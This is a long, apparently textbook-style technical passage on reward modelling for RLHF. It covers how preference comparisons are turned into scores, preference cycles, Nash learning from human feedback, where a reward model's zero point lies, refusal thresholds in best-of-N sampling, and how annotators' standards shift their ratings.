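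The Borda count also does not reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content, the fitted score for mentioning the grant is 1.39 points below the score for leaving it out. If the information is worth −1 to each high-income customer and 20 to each low-income customer, mentioning it is worth 3.2 on average, but the score would be the same if it were worth only 2 to each low-income customer. No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because populations with different average values can make identical choices.

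If hidden context adds the same kind of random error to the value of every answer, the scores still rank answers by their average value. The ranking can go wrong when context affects some answers differently from others, as income does here.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the models received no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and checked whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for each prompt.

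| Training data | Share of jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates conflicting judgments. When they used the average of the range, one version scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of the prompts. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method replaces the single number per answer with a range, but it still evaluates each answer separately. If developers know which instruction each annotator followed, a simpler method is to train one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

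### When attention varies between pairs

Scores can also fail when annotators don't really disagree. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as the difference between the two answers' fully considered values, multiplied by the attention the pair receives. If every pair receives equal attention, scores can still represent the preferences, because the attention only rescales them. In Xing's example, A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, attention varies between pairs, and ε is a small positive number.

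| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

For example, B and C might be the same solution to a mathematics problem, except that C has an error in its last line. A might use a better but longer method that takes more work to compare with either.

All the majorities are right. To find the scores, set r(C) to 0 and match each answer's total share of wins, as before. When log-odds are small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line (a gap of g gives a chance of about 1/2 + g/4), so matching the total wins is the same as matching the total log-odds:

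for A: (r(A) − r(B)) + r(A) = ε + ε

for B: (r(B) − r(A)) + r(B) = −ε + 5ε

The solution is r(A) = 8/3 ε and r(B) = 10/3 ε, which puts B above A. The earlier example, with log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, is the case ε = 0.4. The curve is not quite straight at that size, so the exact scores are somewhat lower, but B still scores above A.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. The calculation assumes equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs. If annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C, the fit would put A first, even though the people and the answers were the same. A pairwise model avoids this mistake because it can learn each of the three majorities separately.

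But we can't learn from a pairwise model why a vote is close. Annotators may split evenly because the answers are close in value or because the difference between them is hidden. Xing distinguishes these cases and proved that choices alone can't show which one applies, because for any values we might assign to the answers, some combination of attention and habitual bias would produce exactly the same choices. This matters most when answers are fluent but subtly misleading, since a near-even vote may only mean that annotators missed the problem.

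Even when attention is known, low attention makes labels far less informative. Suppose the difference in value is 1 and the developer accepts a 5% risk of picking the wrong answer. Xing's formula gives a minimum of four labels when attention is 1. If attention falls to 0.1, only 52.5% of people choose the better answer, and the developer needs at least 325 labels.

A perception experiment provides some evidence that people differ in this way. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. In Xing's analysis, the most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive participant's. People also took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times could help separate real ties from differences that people failed to notice.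 However, judging angles is a different task from reading two long answers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes training language models without converting comparisons into scores. The method starts with a model that estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. This model makes no Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can learn a preference cycle if the data contain one.

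Without scores there may be no best answer, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues compare whole policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a person prefers an answer drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. They look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

which is the policy that does best against its most successful rival. This amounts to a game in which each of two players chooses a policy and tries to write the preferred answer. When both choose π*, neither can gain by switching, and game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium. A player can always get 50% by copying the opponent, so π* gets at least 50% against every rival.

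In the example of the three annotators, a policy that always writes A is a poor choice, because people prefer C to A two-thirds of the time. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time does better. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins 50% of the time when it also writes A, 33% when it writes B and 67% when it writes C, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against a rival that always writes B or always writes C, so no rival can beat it.

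Real answers are too numerous for such a calculation, so training approaches the equilibrium in small steps:

1. The current policy writes one answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, writes another.
3. The pairwise model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first answer, and the algorithm uses this number as the reward.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy, with a KL penalty as in ordinary RLHF, and the process repeats with a new opponent.

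Each answer still receives a number in this procedure, but the number depends on the opponent's answer and changes as the opponent changes.

Munos and colleagues argue that the method also treats a divided population more fairly. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common, and their pooled preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, one answer gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a policy that maximizes the score produces only that answer. If the same type is slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to another answer. The Nash policy gives each answer a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change gradually as the population changes.

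The example exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out the KL penalty that ordinary RLHF uses. With nearly equal scores and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained with the penalty would also give each answer about a third of the time. Even a mixture doesn't satisfy everyone, because whichever answer a user receives, two-thirds of people would have preferred one of the others.

The goals of getting the highest average score and winning the most comparisons can favor different policies, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 10 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 3 against 1, but people prefer the first policy's answer about 51% of the time, because a very large win counts no more than a clear one.

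### Vectors in place of scores

A pairwise model has to read every pair of answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with what they call a general preference model, which reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A fixed formula then compares the vectors. In the simplest case each answer has two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 are

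s(1 ≻ 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

If we swap the answers, the result changes sign. This property, called antisymmetry, guarantees that the chances of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 1 add up to 100%. The verdict can't depend on which answer comes first, whereas with pairwise models it often does.

If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − a₂, the difference between scores in the Bradley-Terry model. If b can vary, the formula can also represent cycles. For example, if the vectors are arrows from the center of a clock, each about 0.89 long, with C pointing to 12, B to 4 and A to 8, then A over B, B over C and C over A all have log-odds of 0.69. These log-odds exactly match the choices of the three annotators. Vectors with more numbers can represent more complicated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues proved that with enough numbers per answer the formula can reproduce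 any set of log-odds between a finite number of answers.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues constructed four datasets of cyclic preferences from an existing collection of answers, with cycles such as honest over truthful, truthful over helpful, and helpful over honest. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. Scores can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry model was sometimes close to the highest accuracy possible with scores. The experiment shows that the vectors can represent cycles, but not how often annotators produce them.

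The vector model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each RewardBench item has only one better and one worse answer to a prompt, and two answers can't form a cycle, so the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the extra numbers help the model learn.

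Results from training policies are less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for three rounds with each kind of reward, using two training methods and two sizes of reward model. They then had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers with its own. In all four combinations, the policy trained with vectors won more often, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points, but its answers were also longer. After an adjustment for length, the policy trained with ordinary scores was ahead in all four.

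### How much scores lose on real votes

To test whether scores can represent real votes, Xing analyzed 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 64 language models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. Scores can represent this group only if 43 independent cycle conditions hold.

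Xing estimated the log-odds for each pair and found the scores whose differences came closest to them. The cyclic share, which is the variation in the log-odds that these scores left unexplained, was 4.2%. Some of it had to be noise, because a few hundred votes on a pair give only a rough estimate. Xing therefore simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming that Bradley-Terry scores were exactly right. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. Under that assumption, a share of 4.2% or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), so no single score per model fits these votes exactly.

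The cyclic share can be above zero even when majorities don't form a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out several levels of consistency. The weakest requires that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, then most prefer A to C. The strongest requires that the majority for A over C also be at least as large as the larger of the other two, which is always true of Bradley-Terry scores. Xing's example with ε meets the weakest requirement but not the strongest, and the same might be true of the Arena votes.

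The departure is also small. Xing measures it in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Predicting the votes from the best-fitting scores, rather than from the observed shares, loses 0.0034 bits per comparison. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates the real loss at about 0.0013 bits. Predicting an even split for a pair that really splits 52 to 48 would lose about as much. In the example where ε is 0.4 and the scores reverse A and B, the loss is about 0.06 bits, more than 40 times larger.

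A defender of scores can reasonably conclude that a reward model loses very little by ignoring cycles. A critic can answer that 0.0013 bits is an average, and that the loss may be concentrated in a few pairs. Xing's breakdown by subject is compatible with this. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, compared with the 4.5% expected from noise, while mathematics prompts showed no excess over noise. But each subject had few votes, and the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The overall finding is not very robust either. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200, but weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side.

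The result is hard to apply to reward models mainly because the items compared are language models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. The votes also come from many people and many prompts. If one model is best at code, another at essays and a third at arithmetic, pooling the prompts can create a cycle, just as pooling the three annotators did, even if scores would fit the answers to each prompt. Pooling can also hide cycles, because opposite cycles on different prompts cancel out. The Arena figure could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of cycles among answers to the same prompt. Measuring that rate would require many judgments of every pair among at least three answers to one prompt, with a record of who made each judgment.

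## The view that comparisons leave out whether an answer is good enough

Even when people's choices fit a set of scores exactly, the scores may not show whether any of the answers is acceptable. Suppose a reward model gives two answers the scores 1 and 0. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first answer. Scores of −3 and −4 have the same gap, so they give the same prediction. If zero marked the line between acceptable and unacceptable, the first pair would contain a good answer and the second none. Comparisons between the two answers can't show which scores are right, because the two sets of scores differ only by a constant added to every answer to the prompt, and that constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

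For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends judging the model by how well it predicts new comparisons, how well calibrated those predictions are, and how systems that use it behave.

### Decisions that depend on the level of a score

Best-of-N sampling always returns an answer, since one of the N has to score highest. A company might prefer its chatbot to pass a question to a human agent when all N answers are poor. The developer could tell the chatbot to refuse whenever the top score is below zero, but this rule is arbitrary if the constant added to each prompt's scores is arbitrary. If the constant for some prompt happens to be 100, the chatbot will never refuse that prompt, and if it is −100, it will always refuse.

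To save computation, a developer could use the same cutoff to stop generating answers once one is good enough. If the constant in a prompt's scores is too high, the search ends with the first answer, however bad. If it is too low, the system uses its whole budget even when the first answer was perfect. Filtering training data with a single cutoff has a similar problem, since it can keep bad answers to one prompt and discard good answers to another.

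Developers often test two language models on the same prompts. They can then compare the models' average scores, because each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels out of the difference. The constants don't cancel if the prompts differ, so a developer can't use average scores to tell whether a chatbot is better at law than at cooking, or whether its answers have become worse since last month, when users were asking other questions.

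Adding several rewards together is also safe, because their constants add up to another constant. With other rules, the ranking can depend on the constants. Suppose a developer wants answers that are both helpful and harmless, and ranks them by the lower of their two scores. Answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 1 and 2. The lower scores are 0 and 1, so B wins. Adding 5 to both harmlessness scores changes no predicted comparison, but the lower scores become 3 and 1, so A wins.

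*Helping or Herding?* (2023) raises this problem for ensembles, in which developers train several reward models for the same task and take the median or minimum of their scores to guard against any one model's errors. If the models have different prompt constants, the median and minimum are meaningless. The paper proposes adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, so that a pair with a gap of 1 tends toward the scores 0.5 and −0.5 in every model. This makes the models consistent, but two terrible answers with the same gap also end up with those scores, so a positive score still doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable.

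Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the zero a meaning by choosing a reference answer for each prompt. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they replace its score r(x, y) with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference))

which is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good in this sense. The prompt constant cancels inside the brackets. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, adding the two transformed scores gives the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good in both respects.

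In one of their examples, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and a second answer beats the reference 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The raw scores, measured from the reference, add up to 4.4 for both answers, because the second answer's high score on one quality offsets its low score on the other. But the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, while the second has a 45% chance.

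Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using raw scores for some and transformed scores for others. The models trained on transformed scores improved on the starting model in both qualities more often than those trained on a weighted sum of raw scores. In a separate test on helpfulness, the researchers kept the log σ formula but replaced the reference score with zero, and the resulting models did worse than those trained on raw scores. This is fairly direct evidence that an arbitrary zero can harm training when the training method depends on the level of the scores.

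The choice of reference determines what "good" means. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's answers to the prompt. By that definition, about 15% of the model's answers to any prompt are good, even when the prompt is so hard that all of them are wrong. The researchers treated the reference as a setting to adjust, lowering it to suit the harder task of training for both qualities at once.

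### The outside option

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose getting the missing information by showing annotators one or more answers to a prompt and letting them pick the best or reject them all. Economists call rejecting everything the outside option, and they use it to model, for example, shoppers who leave without buying anything.

The model extends Bradley-Terry. Let V(i) be the average value that annotators place on answer i, and V(0) the value they place on rejecting everything. Annotators' errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, as before. With J answers, the chance of picking answer i is

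P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(0)) + exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(J))]

Now define the score of an answer as R(i) = V(i) − V(0), its value compared with rejection. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(V(0)) gives

P(i) = exp(R(i)) / [1 + exp(R(1)) + … + exp(R(J))]

P(reject all) = 1 / [1 + exp(R(1)) + … + exp(R(J))]

The ratio of the two chances is exp(R(i)), and taking logarithms gives

R(i) = log P(i) − log P(reject all)

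The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejection. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers would change how often people reject them, so the choices now determine the level of the scores as well as the gaps. The two pairs from the start of this section no longer look alike:

| Scores | Choose the first answer | Choose the second answer | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
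| 1 and 0 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| −3 and −4 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

In both rows, 73% of the people who pick an answer pick the first one.

Developers train the reward model by minimising the average of −log P(option chosen). When an annotator picks an answer, training raises that answer's score and lowers the scores of the others shown. When an annotator rejects every answer, training lowers all their scores.

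Rho and Lee count an answer as acceptable if its score R is above zero. An annotator who sees only that answer accepts it with probability σ(R), so a positive score means that more than half of annotators would accept it. An answer that 49% would reject therefore still passes.

The zero also depends on how developers handle the data. Developers often balance a dataset by discarding some of the choices that outnumber the others, but Rho and Lee show, using an older result from economics, that doing this to rejections shifts every score. Discarding half the rejections adds log 2, or about 0.69, so an answer with a true score of −0.5 would appear acceptable. NVIDIA's researchers discarded every pair that annotators had marked "Neither response is valid" in HelpSteer2-Preference, which left no data to set the zero.

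The model assumes that annotators' errors are independent across answers, which is a weakness. Suppose half of annotators would accept a certain answer, which gives it a score of 0. If they see two nearly identical copies of it, the formula predicts that only a third will reject both. But people who dislike one copy will dislike the other too, so half will still reject both. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn a score of −0.69 for the answer instead of 0. Rho and Lee regard the assumption as a tolerable approximation, but acknowledge that closely related options would need a richer model. A language model's answers to the same prompt are often closely related.

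### Searching for an acceptable answer

Knowing where zero lies doesn't make best-of-N sampling reliable, because the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose a prompt is so hard that every answer is unacceptable, and the reward model wrongly gives 2% of these answers a positive score. The chance that at least one answer gets a positive score is 2% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, with 32. Extra attempts mostly help when good answers are common, but on hard prompts they mainly create more chances for error.

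Rho and Lee therefore raise the cutoff as the number of answers grows. They first identify hard prompts by generating 150 answers to each candidate prompt and looking for prompts where the reward model approves clearly fewer than 5%. If F(r) is the share of answers to these prompts that score r or less, the cutoff τ for N answers solves

F(τ)^N = F(0)

This keeps the chance of approving any of N answers to a hard prompt equal to the chance of approving a single answer with a cutoff of zero. The system generates answers in batches. After each batch, it compares the best answer so far with the cutoff and stops if that answer passes. If no answer has passed when the budget runs out, the system can refuse to respond.

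They tested the method on film reviews. A small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, received the opening words of a review and wrote the rest. A continuation counted as acceptable if its sentiment was positive. An existing sentiment classifier replaced human annotators and gave each text a value between −1 and 1, while rejection always had the value 0. They added random errors to these values and recorded the option with the highest total as the choice. The reward model learned from 10,000 such choices.

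With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the number of unacceptable texts that the reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 with one answer to 210 with 32. Generating the 32 answers in two batches of 16, with cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.75, reduced that number by 70%, to 63.

| | Best of 32 | Two batches of 16, raised cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable texts approved | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable texts turned down | 74 | 548 |
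| Share of approved texts that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable texts approved | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The stricter system rejected about three more acceptable texts for every unacceptable one it stopped. (The paper describes 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.) That trade may be good for a medical chatbot that can hand over to a doctor, but bad for a writing assistant. The two-batch system with the cutoff left at zero was 22% faster than best-of-32 because it could stop after the first batch, but it approved 225 unacceptable texts.

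The experiment supports raising the cutoff more clearly than it supports collecting rejections. The researchers didn't test an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a carefully chosen cutoff, which might also have done well because rejection had the same value for every prompt. The task was also far simpler than judging a chatbot's answers, and none of the rejections came from people.

### Labels for safety and quality

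An earlier method gets a zero from yes-or-no labels. For Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then compared pairs of answers for harmlessness. The researchers trained a cost model, in which a higher number means more harm, on both kinds of judgment. The loss for the labels is

loss = −log σ(s × C(y))

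where C(y) is the cost of answer y, and s is 1 if the answer is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. This equals the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison between y and an imaginary answer with a cost of exactly 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Annotators who label an answer unsafe are in effect judging it more harmful than that borderline answer.

Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below zero. An average allows some harmful answers, since a cost of −3 on one answer offsets a cost of 2 on another. They added an adjustable constant to the average cost to make the limit stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also treats answers with costs above zero as harmful.

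*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to training cost models on comparisons because they force the model to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. The paper shows two safe answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored at 0.80 and 0.70, although that model treats positive costs as unsafe. The paper instead proposes a model that learns only from safe and unsafe labels. But a comparison only requires one cost to be higher than the other, so costs of −2 and −3 would satisfy both the comparison and the labels. The two examples therefore don't establish that comparisons caused the misclassification.

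A safe-or-unsafe label has only two categories, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) divides a scale from 1 to 9 into three regions: bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9). The reward model reads one answer and gives each of the nine ratings a probability, and the score is the average rating under those probabilities. In the basic version, the researchers train the model only on comparisons, maximising the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. In the extended version, some answers are also labelled bad, normal or good, and training moves their probability into the matching region.

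The researchers had experts select 100 good and 100 bad answers and scored them with both versions. The basic version generally scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Adding the labels moved the good answers' scores into the 7–9 range and the bad answers' scores into the 1–3 range. It also reduced the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

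The basic version could separate good answers from bad without any labels, even though comparisons don't set the absolute level of the scores. The rough midpoint probably came from the language model the researchers built the reward model from, which already associates numbers with quality, and from the rating criteria they described in its prompt. The test was also easy because the experts had picked clear cases. A developer choosing a cutoff needs to know how the model scores borderline answers.

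Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. The labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark with verifiably correct answers, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that the labels, which came mostly from an AI system with simple manual corrections, were too coarse for tasks without a verifiable answer. In a role-playing test with 500 questions and five to ten answers to each, their best model's top choice was labeled bad for about 41% of the questions, so a developer who always returned the top choice would have shown users those bad answers.

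### Refusals as candidate answers

A developer can avoid setting a zero point by including a refusal among the candidates. If "I don't have enough information to answer" scores higher than every other answer, best-of-N sampling returns it. Only the order of the scores matters, so the prompt constant doesn't affect which answer is chosen. Someone who thinks scores are enough could accept this solution without changing the Bradley-Terry model.

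Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, created training data of this kind from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question using ten passages of legal text. In half the cases, the researchers had removed the passage that contained the answer. A language model then labeled the responses. Refusals ranked above all attempts to answer when the passage was missing, and below them when it was present. When it was present, the researchers also ranked the attempts by whether the passages supported them and whether they were correct and complete.

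Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral picked the preferred response in 59.3% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the original legal pairs raised its accuracy only to 61.9%. Refusals tend to be much shorter than attempts, and the researchers found that such length differences interfered with learning. When they rewrote responses to be similar in length and added pairs from other subjects, accuracy rose to 84.9%. This shows the model learned to rank refusals against attempts. The researchers did not test whether a system using the model's scores would refuse at the right times.

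Using refusals as candidates also loses some of the information that an outside option would capture. If all four models invented an answer when the necessary passage was missing, their responses tied and the researchers discarded the pairs. An annotator with an outside option could have rejected every response. Rejecting both answers in a pair also differs from preferring a refusal, because an annotator might dislike both and still find them more useful than "I can't answer that".

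### Shifting the scores after training

Some developers add a constant to all the scores after training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifted the reward model's output so that contractor-written answers scored zero on average. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), set the average score of the starting model's answers to zero and also rescaled the scores to have a variance of 1.

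A single shift for all prompts can't set the right constant for each one. Suppose the contractors' answers to two prompts score 5 and −5, which average to zero as intended. On the first prompt, an answer that scores 1 is four points worse than the contractor's. On the second, an answer that scores −1 is four points better. A rule that accepts only positive scores would keep the first answer and discard the second. The shift still keeps scores in a convenient range for training, where each prompt's constant cancels out.

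The scores from the classifier that Sun and colleagues propose don't need to be shifted to make zero meaningful, since a score of zero means that an answer wins half its comparisons. But a bad answer to a hard prompt can win most of its comparisons because the other answers are worse.

### Definitions of "good" in terms of "better"

Philosophers who define "good" in terms of "better" also need a zero point. Brogan uses a thing's negation, and Chisholm and Sosa use something indifferent. The outside option is close to Brogan's zero point, since an answer is acceptable if having it is better than having none of the answers shown. The imaginary borderline answer in Safe RLHF corresponds to Chisholm and Sosa's indifferent thing.

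The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two definitions don't always agree. For example, if nothing is exactly indifferent, then nothing is good by Chisholm and Sosa's definition, but some things can still be good by Brogan's. Safe RLHF avoids this difficulty by assuming that a borderline answer exists, whether or not anyone could write it.

Nicholas Rescher's semantics for preference, from the 1960s, fixes the zero point by setting the value of a statement's negation to minus the value of the statement. If having an answer is two points better than not having it, the answer gets a value of 1 and its absence gets −1. Rho and Lee would give them 2 and 0. Either way, the answer has a positive value exactly when it is better than its absence.

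The logician Sören Halldén showed in 1957 that, under certain assumptions, all neutral things are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the proof, which relies on contraposition, the principle that if p is better than q, then the absence of q is better than the absence of p. Suppose p and q are each exactly as good as their own absence, and p is better than q. By contraposition, the absence of q is better than the absence of p. Since each is as good as its absence, q must also be better than p. This contradicts the assumption that p is better than q, so neither can be better than the other.

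If this applied to chatbots, all prompts would share one zero point, so a borderline answer to a question about drug doses would be exactly as good as a borderline limerick. That is plausible if "good" means how much users gain from having the answer instead of nothing. It is much less plausible if "good" means the quality of the answer, since an answer about doses may have to be very accurate before it is better than none.

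### Whether the zero is absolute

Rho and Lee model this difference by treating the value of rejection as a threshold C(x) that varies with the prompt x. They expect the threshold to be higher for factual questions that demand precision than for creative writing. An answer's score is its value minus this threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 for the dosage question and 0 for the limerick. A dosage answer with a value of 3 and a limerick with a value of 1 then both score 1. Each has a 73% chance of being accepted when shown alone, even though the dosage answer has a higher value.

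The thresholds can't be recovered from the choices. Adding 1 to the value of every answer to a prompt, and to the prompt's threshold, leaves all the scores and predicted choices unchanged. So the prompt constant is still present, but in the underlying values instead of the score, and it can't affect a decision about acceptability. The score's zero point comes from one more comparison, between an answer and the option of rejecting it.

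For some purposes, a developer needs a threshold that varies by prompt. A system deciding whether to refuse or to stop searching should hold answers about drug doses to a higher standard than limericks. A varying threshold also works for filtering if the aim is to keep acceptable answers. Average scores across prompts are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that the answers improved or that users began asking questions with lower thresholds.

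This work did not test whether human annotators supply usable thresholds, since the simulation used the same value of rejection for every prompt. The threshold also depends on the annotators and on what they imagine the user would do without the answer. If a developer replaced lenient annotators with strict ones, the same answers would get lower scores, and some would fall below zero.

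## The view that every judgment assumes a standard nobody stated

An annotator who rates the answer "Paris." on a five-point scale has to decide what counts as a 3. Even if the instructions describe a 3 as acceptable but nothing special, the annotator needs some idea of an ordinary answer to tell whether this one is special. That idea might come from answers seen earlier in the day, from another chatbot, or from what the annotator would have written. On this view, a rating is also a comparison with an answer the annotator remembers or imagines.

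If this is right, developers who switch from comparisons to ratings still get relative scores, measured against a standard they didn't choose and can't see. Even with the outside option, annotators decide what is acceptable.

### Standards that cancel and standards that don't

Let r(x, y) be the value of answer y to prompt x, and let s be the standard. The annotator's judgment of one answer is then

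r(x, y) − s

When the annotator compares answers A and B, the difference between the two judgments is

(r(x, A) − s) − (r(x, B) − s) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The standard cancels if the annotator applies the same one to both answers. Suppose A is always worth 3 and B is always worth 2, but people expect more when a question looks easy, and some annotators are stricter than others. A still comes out 1 ahead of B, because each annotator's standard lowers both answers by the same amount.

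| Situation | Standard | Judgment of A | Judgment of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard prompt | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict annotator | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Lenient annotator | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The gap between A and B is 1 in every row, so under the Bradley-Terry model 73% of people prefer A in each one. The ratings of A alone range from 0.5 to 3. If the strict annotator rates A and the lenient one rates B, the worse answer gets the higher rating, 1.5 against 0.5.

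Developers can reduce this problem by having several randomly chosen annotators rate each answer, or by subtracting each annotator's average rating. Differences in the standard between prompts are harder to deal with. Subtracting each prompt's average rating would remove them, but it would also remove any real difference in how well the chatbot answered each prompt.

Comparisons lose their advantage when the standard for one answer depends on the answer next to it. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1.5 and 1. With one standard for all three, people prefer A to B and B to C with log-odds of 0.5, and A to C with log-odds of 1. But suppose C contains a full worked example, B a brief one and A none. When A appears beside C, annotators notice the missing example and hold A to a standard 1.5 points higher than C's. The log-odds of preferring A to C are now (2 − 1.5) − 1 = −0.5, which favors C. B's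 brief example is too slight to make A look incomplete but enough to keep B from looking incomplete beside C, so the other two preferences stay the same. People now prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce that cycle.

Ratings don't help here if annotators rate two answers side by side, since answer A would get 2 beside B and 0.5 beside C.

If an annotator's bad mood makes every answer seem worse by the same amount, the effect cancels when answers are compared. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful annotation work may instead change which kinds of answers people prefer, and that a lasting change of this sort would remain after averaging over many annotators. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data on it yet.

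### Ratings that depend on other items

Psychologists have long known that people rate the same thing differently depending on what else they are rating. Parducci (1965), in *Category Judgment*, proposed that a rating combines an item's place in the range with its rank:

judgment = w × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (share of the other items that rank below it)

The weight w is often about one half. Suppose an annotator rates four answers worth 0, 2, 4 and 6. The answer worth 4 lies two-thirds of the way up the range and ranks above two of the other three, so its judgment is 0.67, or 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the four answers are worth 2, 4, 8 and 10 instead, the same answer lies a quarter of the way up and ranks above only one other. Its judgment falls to 0.29, or about 2.8 on the scale.

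The effect extends beyond sizes and sounds to moral judgments. In an experiment that Parducci described in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), students rated how wrong various misdeeds were, and they judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the rest of the list was worse. Annotators might do something similar with chatbots. If they rate a weak chatbot's answers one month and a stronger chatbot's the next, the average rating could stay about the same because the range they judge against moved up with the answers.

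Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) took the idea further in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. In the task they studied, a person hears one tone from a fixed set, says which number it has, and then learns the correct number. People make many mistakes, even with tones that they can easily tell apart when they hear them one after the other. The researchers explained this with a model in which people have no lasting memory of how each tone sounds. Leaving out random error, the model is roughly

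answer = correct number of the last tone + (perceived change since that tone) / (size of one step)

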